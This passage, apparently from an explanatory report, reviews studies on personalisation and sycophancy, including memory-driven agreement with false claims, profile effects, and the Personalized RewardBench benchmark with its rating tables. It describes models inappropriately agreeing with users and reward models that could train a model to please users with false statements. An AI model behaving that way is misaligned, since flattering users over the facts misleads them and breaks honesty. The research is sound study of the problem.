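| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 55.8 to 62.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 | 52.1 to 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 40.8 to 56.9 |

The facts hadn't changed, and the same models had resisted most of the claims without memory. The memory systems retrieved personal details even for unrelated questions, and the models gave those details more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse.

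Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that including a user's profile raised models' inappropriate agreement about as much for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94 points). They suggest leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a task may call for correcting the user.

Some evidence also suggests that the separation is achievable. History didn't significantly raise GPT 5.1's sycophancy in Jain and colleagues' tests, and a profile hardly affected Claude 4.6 Opus. But neither result shows how well those models adapted to the user in other ways, and a model that ignored the profile completely would have done just as well.

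Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, provide evidence that an answer can suit a person without becoming less accurate. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair meets criteria specific to the user, and the other deliberately misses them. Human judges rated both from 1 to 5, and the table gives the range of average ratings across three subject areas:

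| Quality | Answer that suits the user | Answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |
| Fit with the user's criteria | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |

The answers differed greatly in how well they suited the user, but accuracy stayed high, and the personalised answers were rated slightly more accurate. The best reward model chose the answer that suited the user only 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. It did not see the user's history, so part of its success may have come from the small differences in general quality and from criteria that most people share.

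The benchmark also predicted which reward models would be useful in practice somewhat better than two earlier benchmarks did. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to train a small language model and ranked the results by how well the answers met each user's criteria. This ranking had a correlation of 0.37 with the benchmark's own ranking (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks. This is weak evidence because it comes from only six reward models. The scores also covered only personal criteria, so a reward model that taught the language model to please users with false statements could still have ranked highly. To check for this, the benchmark would need pairs of answers in which the one that suits the user is wrong and the other is right.

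One of the benchmark's experiments suggests a practical safeguard. Reward models made worse choices when given a user's raw history. They did better when a second model first turned the history into a list of criteria for the current question, often better than with no history at all. People can read such a list. If the assistant at the law firm wrote down what it had inferred from the supervisor's scores, she could keep "one page" and "termination clause first" and cross out "leave out doubtful clauses" before it affected another summary.
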